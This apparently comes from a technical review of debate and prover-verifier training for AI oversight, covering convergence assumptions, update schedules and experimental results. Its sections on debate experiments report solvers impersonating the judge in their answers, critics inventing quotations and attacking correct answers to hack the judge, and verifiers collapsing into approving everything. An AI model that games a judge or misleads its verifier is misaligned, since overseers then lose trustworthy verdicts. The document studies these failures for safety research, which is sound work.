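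Low regret implies correct answers only if the equilibrium is honest, and Chen and colleagues assume that it is. Lechner and colleagues instead assume that the debaters must learn how the judge decides. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, provided the judge makes no mistakes. But regret can remain high. In one of their examples, debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

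### The theorems' assumptions and debate training

| Assumption | Results that need it | Debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave objective | Extragradient, optimistic and anchored methods | Fails in general for network weights |
| Zero-sum rewards | Nash guarantees for averages | Holds for win-or-lose rewards; penalties for length or for leaving a reference policy can break it |
| Separate parameters for each player | Most two-player theorems | Often fails, because one model plays both roles |
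| Exact gradients, or noise that the method can average out | Nearly all last-iterate theorems | Gradients are very noisy, often with one verdict per debate |
| A start near a solution, with no flat directions for the follower | Timescale separation | Developers cannot check the start, and networks usually have flat directions |
| A follower close to its best response | Prover-estimator debate | Extra updates help, but nobody can confirm that they are enough |
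| Separate control of each option's probability | Multiplicative weights and tabular preference methods | Fails, because all responses share the same weights |
| A best-response oracle | Regret minimisation in large games | Reinforcement learning is an approximation with no guarantee |
| Use of the average strategy | Regret guarantees | Developers normally deploy the last iterate |
| A game that stays fixed | All of these results | Holds with a frozen judge and fixed questions, but not when training continues on new questions during deployment |

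## Experiments with provers and verifiers: who leads and how often each is updated

Prover-estimator debate requires the prover to commit to a strategy first, while prover-verifier games require the verifier to commit first and the prover to respond. Researchers have trained prover-verifier pairs since 2021, but mostly without enforcing this order.

### Why the order matters

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can settle on a fixed answer and never learn to check a proof. If the prover commits first, it does best by making its messages uninformative.

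A small game shows why. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to guess it from the prover's message alone. The prover always argues for 1, and its loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to 1. It can send either a token that reveals the input or a blank token, but it can't send the token for 1 when the input is 0, just as a false claim has no valid proof.

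If the prover commits to revealing the input, the verifier learns to assign probability 0 to 1 whenever the input is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can only answer 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The prover has this incentive to hide the input because its loss is logarithmic. If its reward were instead the probability the verifier assigns to 1, it would average ½ with either strategy.

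If neither player leads, training can still end at the useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. Having the verifier lead rules this out, because the prover's best response to a verifier that commits to checking proofs is to supply them.

### A fast follower is not enough

Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the good protocol in this small game when the players move simultaneously, and the useless one when the prover leads. Their proof for the simultaneous version assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so the verifier stays close to its best response in both versions. The results differ because only the leading prover's gradient includes the verifier's reaction.

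Suppose the prover reveals the input half the time and sends a blank otherwise. With a mild penalty on certainty (coefficient 0.1), the verifier's best response gives 1 a probability of 0.92 after a proof and 0.5 after a blank. If the prover treats these probabilities as fixed, its loss falls at a rate of 0.61 as it sends more proofs. But sending more proofs also lowers the probability the verifier gives 1 after a blank, which hurts the prover when the input is 0. When the gradient includes this effect, the loss rises at a rate of 0.23, and the prover learns to send fewer proofs.

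In a zero-sum game, the two gradients would agree, because when the follower is at its best response, a small change in its strategy has no first-order effect on its own payoff, and therefore none on the leader's. If the follower learns fast enough, the other player automatically becomes a leader. This is why the stability threshold for learning-rate ratios applies to zero-sum games but does not carry over directly to provers and verifiers.

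The missing term matters less when the verifier leads, provided the prover can tailor its message to each question. For a given question, the message affects both losses only by changing the verifier's probability of answering yes. Once the prover has maximised that probability, small changes to the message affect neither loss. A neural prover can't tailor its messages completely because it uses the same weights for every question.

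Even a very fast prover can't rescue a verifier that ignores it, because the prover then has no gradient to follow.

### The first experiments

Anil and colleagues used alternating updates to look for a Nash equilibrium instead of trying to make the verifier lead, because the gradients needed for that often take too much computation. They then tested whether the resulting verifier was as robust as a leader's strategy should be.

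In the small game, with 16 tokens, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. Making the prover the follower would require the opposite, with more updates for the prover than for the verifier. They found that the extra verifier updates helped stop the verifier from ignoring messages early in training. On the task with coloured plus signs, they first trained the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its early messages would contain useful information. Pretraining it to convergence made the results worse.

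In the plus-sign task, the prover and verifier were each updated once per round at first. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive rounds, the experimenters increased the number of prover updates per round, up to 15. The prover was therefore updated more often late in training, when the verifier was already using the prover's messages.

To test the frozen verifiers, they trained the prover for another 500 steps and also optimised the messages directly, without a prover network. In the small game, the verifier accepted every true claim and no false ones under both attacks. On the plus-sign task, it did equally well against the retrained prover and had a precision of 0.99 against optimised messages. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to fool on both tasks.

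The plus-sign results come from the best of four random seeds, at the checkpoint that best resisted attack. Anil and colleagues report that the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training". Their experiment is good evidence that training can find a robust verifier, but it provides little evidence that the last iterate will be robust.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A single prover model played either the helpful or the sneaky role, depending on the prompt. The verifier read a problem and a proposed solution and gave the solution a score, V.

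The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Its loss on each pair was

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), plus a small penalty on squared scores to keep them near zero. The loss falls as the correct solution's score rises above the incorrect one's.

Their theorem concerns an idealised version in which scores lie between 0 and 1. It connects verifier-leading equilibria to two properties:

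- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always produces a correct solution, and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover could produce.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold exactly when the verifier and provers form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The result requires that a solution that suits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) always receives more reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that suit the role, the reward must increase with the verifier's score.

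If the verifier is sound, the sneaky prover can't score above 0. If the verifier is unsound, some incorrect solution has a positive score, and a best-responding sneaky prover will find it. The verifier then makes an error that it could have avoided by committing to a better strategy.

The theorem assumes that provers can choose any solution to each problem separately, and its proof takes for granted that some verifier makes no errors. Neither assumption holds exactly for language models. Kirchner and colleagues also note that there is no guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

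### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues alternated long phases of training instead of single gradient steps. Each round had three stages:

1. They trained a verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover against it with reinforcement learning, usually for thousands of steps.
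3. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, then returned both models to their initial weights.

Only the mixture of training data changed from one round to the next.

Unlike in simultaneous gradient play, only one model's weights change in each phase, so the players can't rotate around each other within a phase. The weights also can't spiral outward across rounds, because they return to the same starting point each round.

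The rounds could still cycle. The verifier learns from the whole history of provers, as in fictitious play, but each prover responds only to the latest verifier. If two players used exact best responses of this kind in matching pennies, the player responding to the latest move would always choose the side the other doesn't expect, which would keep its own history balanced between heads and tails. Its average would approach the equilibrium, but its latest move would keep switching.

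The verifier is also only partly a leader. It commits first in each round, and the prover then trains long enough to come close to a best response. But the verifier trains on provers from earlier rounds, so its updates don't account for how the next prover will exploit it.

### What the rounds achieved

When the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing incorrect solutions. Sharing weights with the helpful prover could have caused this, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers. These provers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from rounds after the first. These attacks give only a lower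 bound on exploitability, and Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete.

Verifier size affected whether the method worked. Results were similar for verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size. At 1/10,000, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the two were so similar that the prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Poor tuning might also explain both failures.

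The reward that meets the theorem's conditions worked worse in training than one that violates them. With the first reward, a prover received the verifier's score if its solution suited its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sneaky prover succeeded faster in round 3 than in round 1 under this reward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles soon adopted different styles, which let the verifier judge solutions by style instead of correctness.

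The reward that Kirchner and colleagues preferred also penalised any solution with a below-average verifier score, even if it suited the role. This put more pressure on the sneaky prover to look convincing. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. A reward can therefore have the right equilibria and still be a poor choice for reaching them, although the researchers may not have tuned the two rewards equally well.

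The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, but remained less accurate than a model trained only to get correct answers. As that model trained, its solutions became long and eventually hard to understand, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's, although it solved many more problems. This comparison used 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgements. A pilot with ten people suggested that sneaky solutions became harder to detect, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

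### Comparing protocols

The proof of reliability by Anil and colleagues requires the existence of a verifier that never makes an error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that many useful proof systems allow a small chance of accepting a false claim, and that the equivalence between equilibria and valid proofs then fails. They restored the equivalence with a protocol that lets the verifier ask the prover several questions, and with losses that depend on the worst input instead of the average over inputs. Their experiments still trained on average performance.

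In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. Verifiers became nearly perfect with the question-asking protocol but did not improve with debate or the single-message protocol. Questions suit this task because a verifier can pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for its match in the other.

The second experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program contained a bug. In each of eight training rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on all the earlier conversations in which the models had succeeded. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the two question-asking protocols gained the most, about 11%.

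In debate, and when the verifier worked alone, training made the verifier reject too many programs. It already tended to reject them, and because its training data included only correct verdicts, the data contained few acceptances and each round strengthened the bias. Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the problem by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true answer in a share of the training examples that began at 80% and fell to zero. Under every protocol, this lowered the proportion of programs that the verifier always misjudged, but average accuracy rose under some protocols and fell under others.

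### Ways to make one player a follower

There are four main ways to approximate leadership in training:

| Method | What the trainer does | Cost for language models |
|---|---|---|
| More inner steps | Updates the follower several times per leader update | Each follower update needs newly sampled responses, so ten updates cost about ten times as much as one |
| Faster learning rate | Updates both equally often, with larger steps for the follower | Almost no extra computation, but large steps can destabilise the follower, so the leader may have to slow down |
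| Training to near convergence | Trains the follower until it nearly stops improving | A full reinforcement learning run for each leader move, which limits training to a few rounds |
| Differentiating through the response | Adds the follower's predicted reaction to the leader's gradient | Needs second derivatives of the follower's loss, which are very expensive for large models |

The first three methods bring the follower close to its best response, but the leader still treats that response as fixed. Differentiating through the response adds the missing term. If v and p are the weights of a leading verifier and a following prover, with losses L_v and L_p, the verifier's full gradient is

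∂L_v/∂v − (∂²L_p/∂v∂p) · (∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ · (∂L_v/∂p)

The second term accounts for how the prover's best response will change and how that will affect the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 result by Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff that this kind of update converges locally, with high probability, to a neighbourhood of a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower learns much faster than the leader.

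For a prover with a billion weights, the matrix to be inverted has 10¹⁸ entries. Approximate methods can avoid writing it out, but Hammond and Adam-Day still consider the calculation intractable for large models. Networks also usually have flat directions, so the inverse does not exist. When the prover generates text, the trainer has to estimate these derivatives from sampled responses, which adds noise.

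Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) reduces computation by replacing the inverse with the follower's learning rate. The leader then anticipates one gradient step by the follower instead of a full best response, much as unrolling does in GANs. LOLA may fail to converge. Hammond and Adam-Day used neither LOLA nor the full correction in their experiments.

### A faster follower in a preference game

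In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained a leader and a follower to find errors in preference models. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and writes an alternative. The follower is trained to make five preference models disagree about which answer is better, while the leader is trained to keep them in agreement. Apart from penalties for moving away from the reference policies, the players' objectives are exactly opposed, so the leader doesn't need the second-derivative correction.

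For tabular policies, the last iterate provably converges geometrically to the Stackelberg equilibrium of the penalised game. Each player's effective step is its learning rate times its penalty strength, and the result requires the follower's to be larger than the leader's and at most 1.

This game is unusually easy to solve because the follower sees the leader's answer. The follower's best reply to an answer does not depend on how often the leader gives it, so the tabular follower's updates do not depend on the leader's policy. The follower converges on its own, and the leader then trains against an almost fixed follower, so the two can't cycle.

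Neural networks don't have this separation, because the follower uses the same weights to reply to every answer. Formenti and colleagues found that training language models was very sensitive to the two learning rates and often became unstable. Gradually raising the learning rates in the usual way did not help, but they solved the problem by also raising the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's, starting from 1.

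After training, 9.6% of the pair's comparisons both caused strong disagreement and exposed an error in the preference models, up from 4.4% for the untrained pair. An AI judge decided what counted as an error. In another test, a follower trained against a leader that was also being trained followed instructions better than one trained against a frozen leader. This comparison supports training both players, but it does not show the best ratio of updates between them.

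### When one model is both prover and verifier

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) removed the distinction between leader and follower by using one set of weights for both roles. The model answers a prompt, then checks its answer against a list of requirements. Its reward is the share of requirements it judges the answer to meet.

The model can raise this reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and the gradient does not favour either. In the second case, the verifier may come to approve nearly every requirement whether or not the answer meets it, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". Since the model also judges its own typical answers, it may already be overconfident about the mistakes it tends to make.

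They measured the effect on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps while its measured reward improved. They describe this fall as consistent with always-yes collapse.

A separate run suggests that updating the verifier caused the decline. When a frozen copy of the initial model acted as verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The frozen verifier was too weak to improve the model, but the model couldn't make it more lenient. The runs differed in length, so the comparison is inexact.

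Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model by also training it as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, penalising some "yes" votes on answers that had failed the overall check, and taking several votes on each requirement. The best version scored 77.0% after 100 steps. The same initial model reached 84–85% after 500 steps with separate, stronger verifiers.

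Neither role opposes the other, so this collapse is not a failure of opponents to converge. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful and sneaky provers also shared weights, but the verifier was a separate model that learned from correct labels, so it was not rewarded for approving everything.

### Whether anyone has isolated the schedule

None of these studies reports comparing update schedules with everything else held equal. Anil and colleagues came closest by trying between 1 and 50 verifier updates per prover update. They found that five made training on the small game more stable. On the plus-sign task, one update was faster and worked as well as more. They did not publish results for each setting.

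Kirchner and colleagues varied the reward and the verifier's size, and their stopping rules differed between experiments, but they always trained in rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day compared protocols, using one kind of training for each task.

A fair comparison would give every schedule the same initial models, reward and total computation. It would then attack each final verifier with the same budget over several random seeds. Choosing the best checkpoint instead, as in the plus-sign experiment, could hide the instability that the schedule is supposed to prevent.

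## Experiments with debaters trained by reinforcement learning

The first experiments that trained language models to debate assigned each debater a side. In 2023, Anthropic trained a debater and a judge together, using questions about passages that only the debater could read. The judge learned from the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find a link between debater strength and judge accuracy on a similar task. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the initial ones, although it never trained on those debaters' arguments.

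A debater with an assigned side cannot reveal whether training leads a model to choose true answers. Several experiments from 2026 let the first player propose its own answer. They also give the first good look at how debate training goes wrong. Four failures leave different traces in the records of a training run:

| Failure | Trace |
|---|---|
| Cycling | Win rates may look steady, but later players lose to much earlier opponents |
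| Domination by one player | One player wins almost every debate |
| Judge hacking (winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right) | Win rates hold or rise while verdicts become less accurate |
| Failure to learn | The players stay close to where they started |

These can overlap. A critic may dominate, for example, by hacking the judge.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

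Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right, and each player's reward is its share of the votes. The judge solves about 66% of the problems by itself. The trained model starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it, so the judge is weaker than the players for most of training.

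| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

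The difference after the peak matters more, because developers would use debate where they have no correct answers. They could not pick out the best checkpoint, so they would need training to settle at a good solution. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and after 30% of training about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

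Part of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's role. The main comparison has no single-player run at the lower rate, so it can't show how much the slowdown alone would have delayed the hacking. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

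The solver's initial behaviour made little difference to peak accuracy. When the solver was prompted to give wrong answers, accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak.

### Domination by the critic

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer messages and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed. They think the critic has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its attack to a finished solution, which has to withstand whatever attack the critic chooses.

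A little algebra helps to explain why domination is harmful. Suppose the solver is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The solver's average reward is then

b + p(a − b)

Being right more often therefore increases the solver's reward only in proportion to a − b. If the critic wins every debate, a and b are both zero, and the solver gains nothing from being right. This would explain why the solver stopped improving, but not why it collapsed. Training was still updating the shared weights for the critic's role, which may have made the solver worse, but the preliminary runs do not establish the cause.

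The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit changes the game. If the critic needs 300 words to explain a subtle error, it may no longer be able to win by pointing it out. The limited game could then have an equilibrium in which the solver makes subtle errors that would have made it lose the original game. The penalty for exceeding the limit is also soft, so the critic gains by writing more whenever the extra votes are worth more than the penalty.

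Timescale separation would call for the opposite remedy, a critic that learns faster, because the solver leads and the critic responds. But the critic's best response is whichever critique most persuades the judge. When long or forceful critiques mislead the judge, speeding up the critic's learning brings training closer to the equilibrium of a game that rewards misleading critiques.

### Judge hacking by the critic

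In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the critic also hacked the judge while the solver kept improving. The experimenters trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Proposals became more accurate over training and ended up better than those of a model trained to persuade the same judge without a critic, but worse than those of a model trained on correct answers.

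Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the proposal was correct and then attacked it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. In that version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. When Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct also served as the judge, accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

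The experimenters blame two rules of the game. The critic is rewarded only for persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, so it has no incentive to admit that a proposal is right. It also speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious attack, or having both players submit final statements at the same time.

Under the formula for the solver's reward, proposals can improve while verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers (a) and 70% of wrong ones (b), and later, under the critic's influence, accepts 30% and 10%. The difference, a − b, is 20 percentage points in both cases, so the solver's incentive to be right is unchanged. But if the solver is right 90% of the time, the share of correct verdicts falls from 84% to 36%. A developer who only wants a good solver might accept this. Kenton and colleagues take that view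 of their own protocol, since they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. However, a and b may converge as the critic improves, which would weaken the solver's incentive to be right.

This experiment provides weaker evidence than the one with Gemini models. The published comparison used a single random seed, and the experimenters had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the baseline without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the initial model could already solve most of the problems. They think this led the experimenters to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

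The incentives had a similar effect in the experiments with Gemini models. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic prompted to attack. Some experiments used a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a rebuttal kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

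Judge hacking does not require an opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models to produce answers that they themselves would judge correct, with their reasoning suppressed. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Better convergence would not have helped, because the training was optimising a faulty reward. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's.

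### Whether the players were cycling

A steady win rate cannot rule out cycling, so Kenton and colleagues also ran debates between neighbouring checkpoints. In the version with a 100-word limit, they paired solvers and critics from the same point in training, and from points 5% of the run apart. Later solvers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics against a fixed solver until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the experimenters saw no clear cycling.

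Matching pennies gives an idea of what such a test can detect. Suppose both players' probabilities of showing heads circle between 0.1 and 0.9, and one lap takes the whole training run. Against the same mismatcher, a copy of the matcher saved 5% of the run later wins more often than the earlier copy, by about 5 percentage points on average and by between about zero and 10 points depending on the point in the lap. Distinguishing a 5-point difference from chance takes roughly 800 games per pairing, though pooling many pairings would reduce the number each one needs.

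Slower or smaller cycles are harder to detect. If a cycle took twice as long as the run, the average gain would be 2.5 points. If it took the whole run but the probabilities moved only between 0.3 and 0.7, the gain would be about 1.2 points. A cycle lasting exactly 5% of the run would be undetectable because neighbouring checkpoints would be identical. The test is therefore reasonable evidence against a large cycle that takes about as long as the run, but not against a slow or small one. Reducing the learning rate fourfold also makes any cycle about four times slower, so one that would have taken half the run at the original rate would take two full runs.

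A slow cycle can also look like progress when neighbouring checkpoints are compared, because each player keeps adapting to exploit its opponent's current strategy. The early gains in cross-play could therefore have come from the first part of such a cycle. But the solver's accuracy rose over the same period, so at least some of the learning was real.

Comparing distant checkpoints would give a clearer answer. In the matching-pennies example, a matcher saved three-quarters of a lap after a mismatcher does 16 points worse against it, on average, than the matcher saved at the same time as the mismatcher. Steady progress would not produce that reversal. Arnesen and colleagues had already run a round-robin tournament between checkpoints. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, which cannot represent a cycle, although the underlying pairwise win rates can.

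Stability is harder to interpret when the two players share weights. On the game f = xy, if x and y are both set to a single weight w, the minimising player's gradient step changes w by −hw and the maximising player's step changes it by +hw, where h is the learning rate. The two steps cancel, so w stays at its starting value, although only w = 0 is an equilibrium. Neighbouring checkpoints would be identical, and a cross-play test would show perfect stability.

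A language model receives a different prompt for each role, so its two gradients are unlikely to cancel this completely, but Kenton and colleagues list interference between the roles as a possible drawback of sharing weights. Separate weights would avoid this interference but double the memory needed. Even with shared weights, cycling can still occur in models with many weights, as it does in self-play with cyclic preferences.

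Even a full tournament would include only opponents that training had already produced, so it could not replace training a new opponent against the frozen solver or critic.

### Players that barely learned

Prover-estimator debate relies on the prover leading and the estimator staying close to its best response to the prover. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train it with that order of play. The players began as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the task was to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger language models served as an oracle that labelled subclaims true or false. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to those labels. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from its initial policy.

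The prover's policy hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities fluctuated without clearly improving. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability near 50%.

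Guan and Hou attribute these results to a "fundamental incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that gradient training does not turn the incentives at equilibrium into strategies that models can learn. They argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale.

A simpler explanation, that the prover was updated too few times to learn much, fits the results better. If the incentives had misled the players, the prover should have learned a bad strategy that its reward favored, but its strategy barely changed. It was updated only every fifth iteration, which gives 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations and 24 in the 120-iteration run with the largest model.

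The estimator's failure is even harder to attribute to the game. The estimator learned from labelled examples, as an ordinary classifier does, and it didn't have to adapt to a changing opponent because the prover barely changed. Small models, incoherent subclaims and noisy labels could explain both players' failures without reference to equilibria. Guan and Hou mention most of these problems as limitations.

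As future work, they propose a run with a frozen estimator, which would help separate the explanations. If the prover could not learn to exploit even an estimator that never changed, the interaction between two learning players could not be the cause. Even if their experiment had succeeded, the main question would remain open, because their estimator learned from the oracle's labels, which developers who need debate would not have.

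Brown, Kirch and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that learning can stall while the best strategy stays the same. They first fine-tuned a critic to accept false statements about health, then trained it with reinforcement learning to catch a frozen model's lies. When the critic accepted a health lie, a simulated judge penalised it with probability c and otherwise rewarded it, so accepting the lie earned 1 − c on average, while exposing it earned 1. Exposing the lie was best for every c they tested, but at c = 0.1 the advantage was only a tenth as large as at c = 1.

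Even with c = 1, the critic was still improving after 6,380 steps, when it caught about 74% of the health lies. A critic without the initial fine-tuning levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the two grew as c fell. Lowering c also made the reward noisier over most of the range, so the experiment does not show how much of the delay came from the smaller advantage.

They then trained debaters on full debates through self-play, starting from a model that answered every question wrongly. The prompt told both players to keep answering wrongly on health questions only. Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates widened the gap. Health lagged because learning on other subjects had stopped transferring to it, and it made up only about 14% of the training questions. Successful collusion was not the cause, since the judge usually caught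 and penalised the players. When health made up half of the questions, it recovered at the same rate as the other subjects. A developer who watched only average accuracy could therefore think that training had finished when it had barely begun on a rare topic.

Kenton and colleagues found another case of slow learning when they used correct answers to train a critic against fixed solutions. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but another, rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, improved only slowly. The model could recognise errors, but the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade to reward it reliably for explaining them.

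### Whether the critic needs training

A fixed critic would give the solver an unchanging objective, so cycling and domination by a trained critic would matter much less if a fixed one worked just as well. Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, which approximates training by generating many responses and favouring the highest-scoring ones. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. The calculation favours the most damaging critiques of each solution, then the solutions that hold up best against them.

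The experimenters can vary the pressure on each player separately. If they rank 50 solutions by score and take the best of n random draws, the solution with rank k (where 50 is the highest) has a probability of

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

of being chosen. The top solution's probability is 2% when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10.

On coding problems and formal proofs, using only the judge to select solutions made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem. Selecting the most damaging critiques had no further measurable effect, so a prompted critic seemed to provide most of the benefit. A rebuttal round further improved accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

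This is not strong evidence that training the critic is useless. The main results cover only 28 questions, and the error bars are too wide to reveal a small benefit. Arcadia Alignment also notes that selection cannot reproduce learning across questions, which is how a critic trained by reinforcement learning might discover a trick that works on the judge for every question. The method also cannot cycle, because it works backwards through a fixed set of responses, choosing the critiques first and then the solutions. It approximates the outcome of a game in which the solver moves first, but does not show whether gradient steps would reach that outcome.

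Experiments with reinforcement learning have so far favoured training both players. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a frozen critic did no better than training without one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also found that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones, but they changed how the critic is rewarded. Their critic names one likely error, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that would break a program, and earns a reward only if an external checker confirms that the error is real.

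This method achieved 88.9% factual precision on eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. It also used about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. Emotive language has no effect on a program test, so the critic can dominate only by finding real errors or faults in the checker. Debate is intended for questions that have no such checker, where the critic's reward must depend on persuading a judge.
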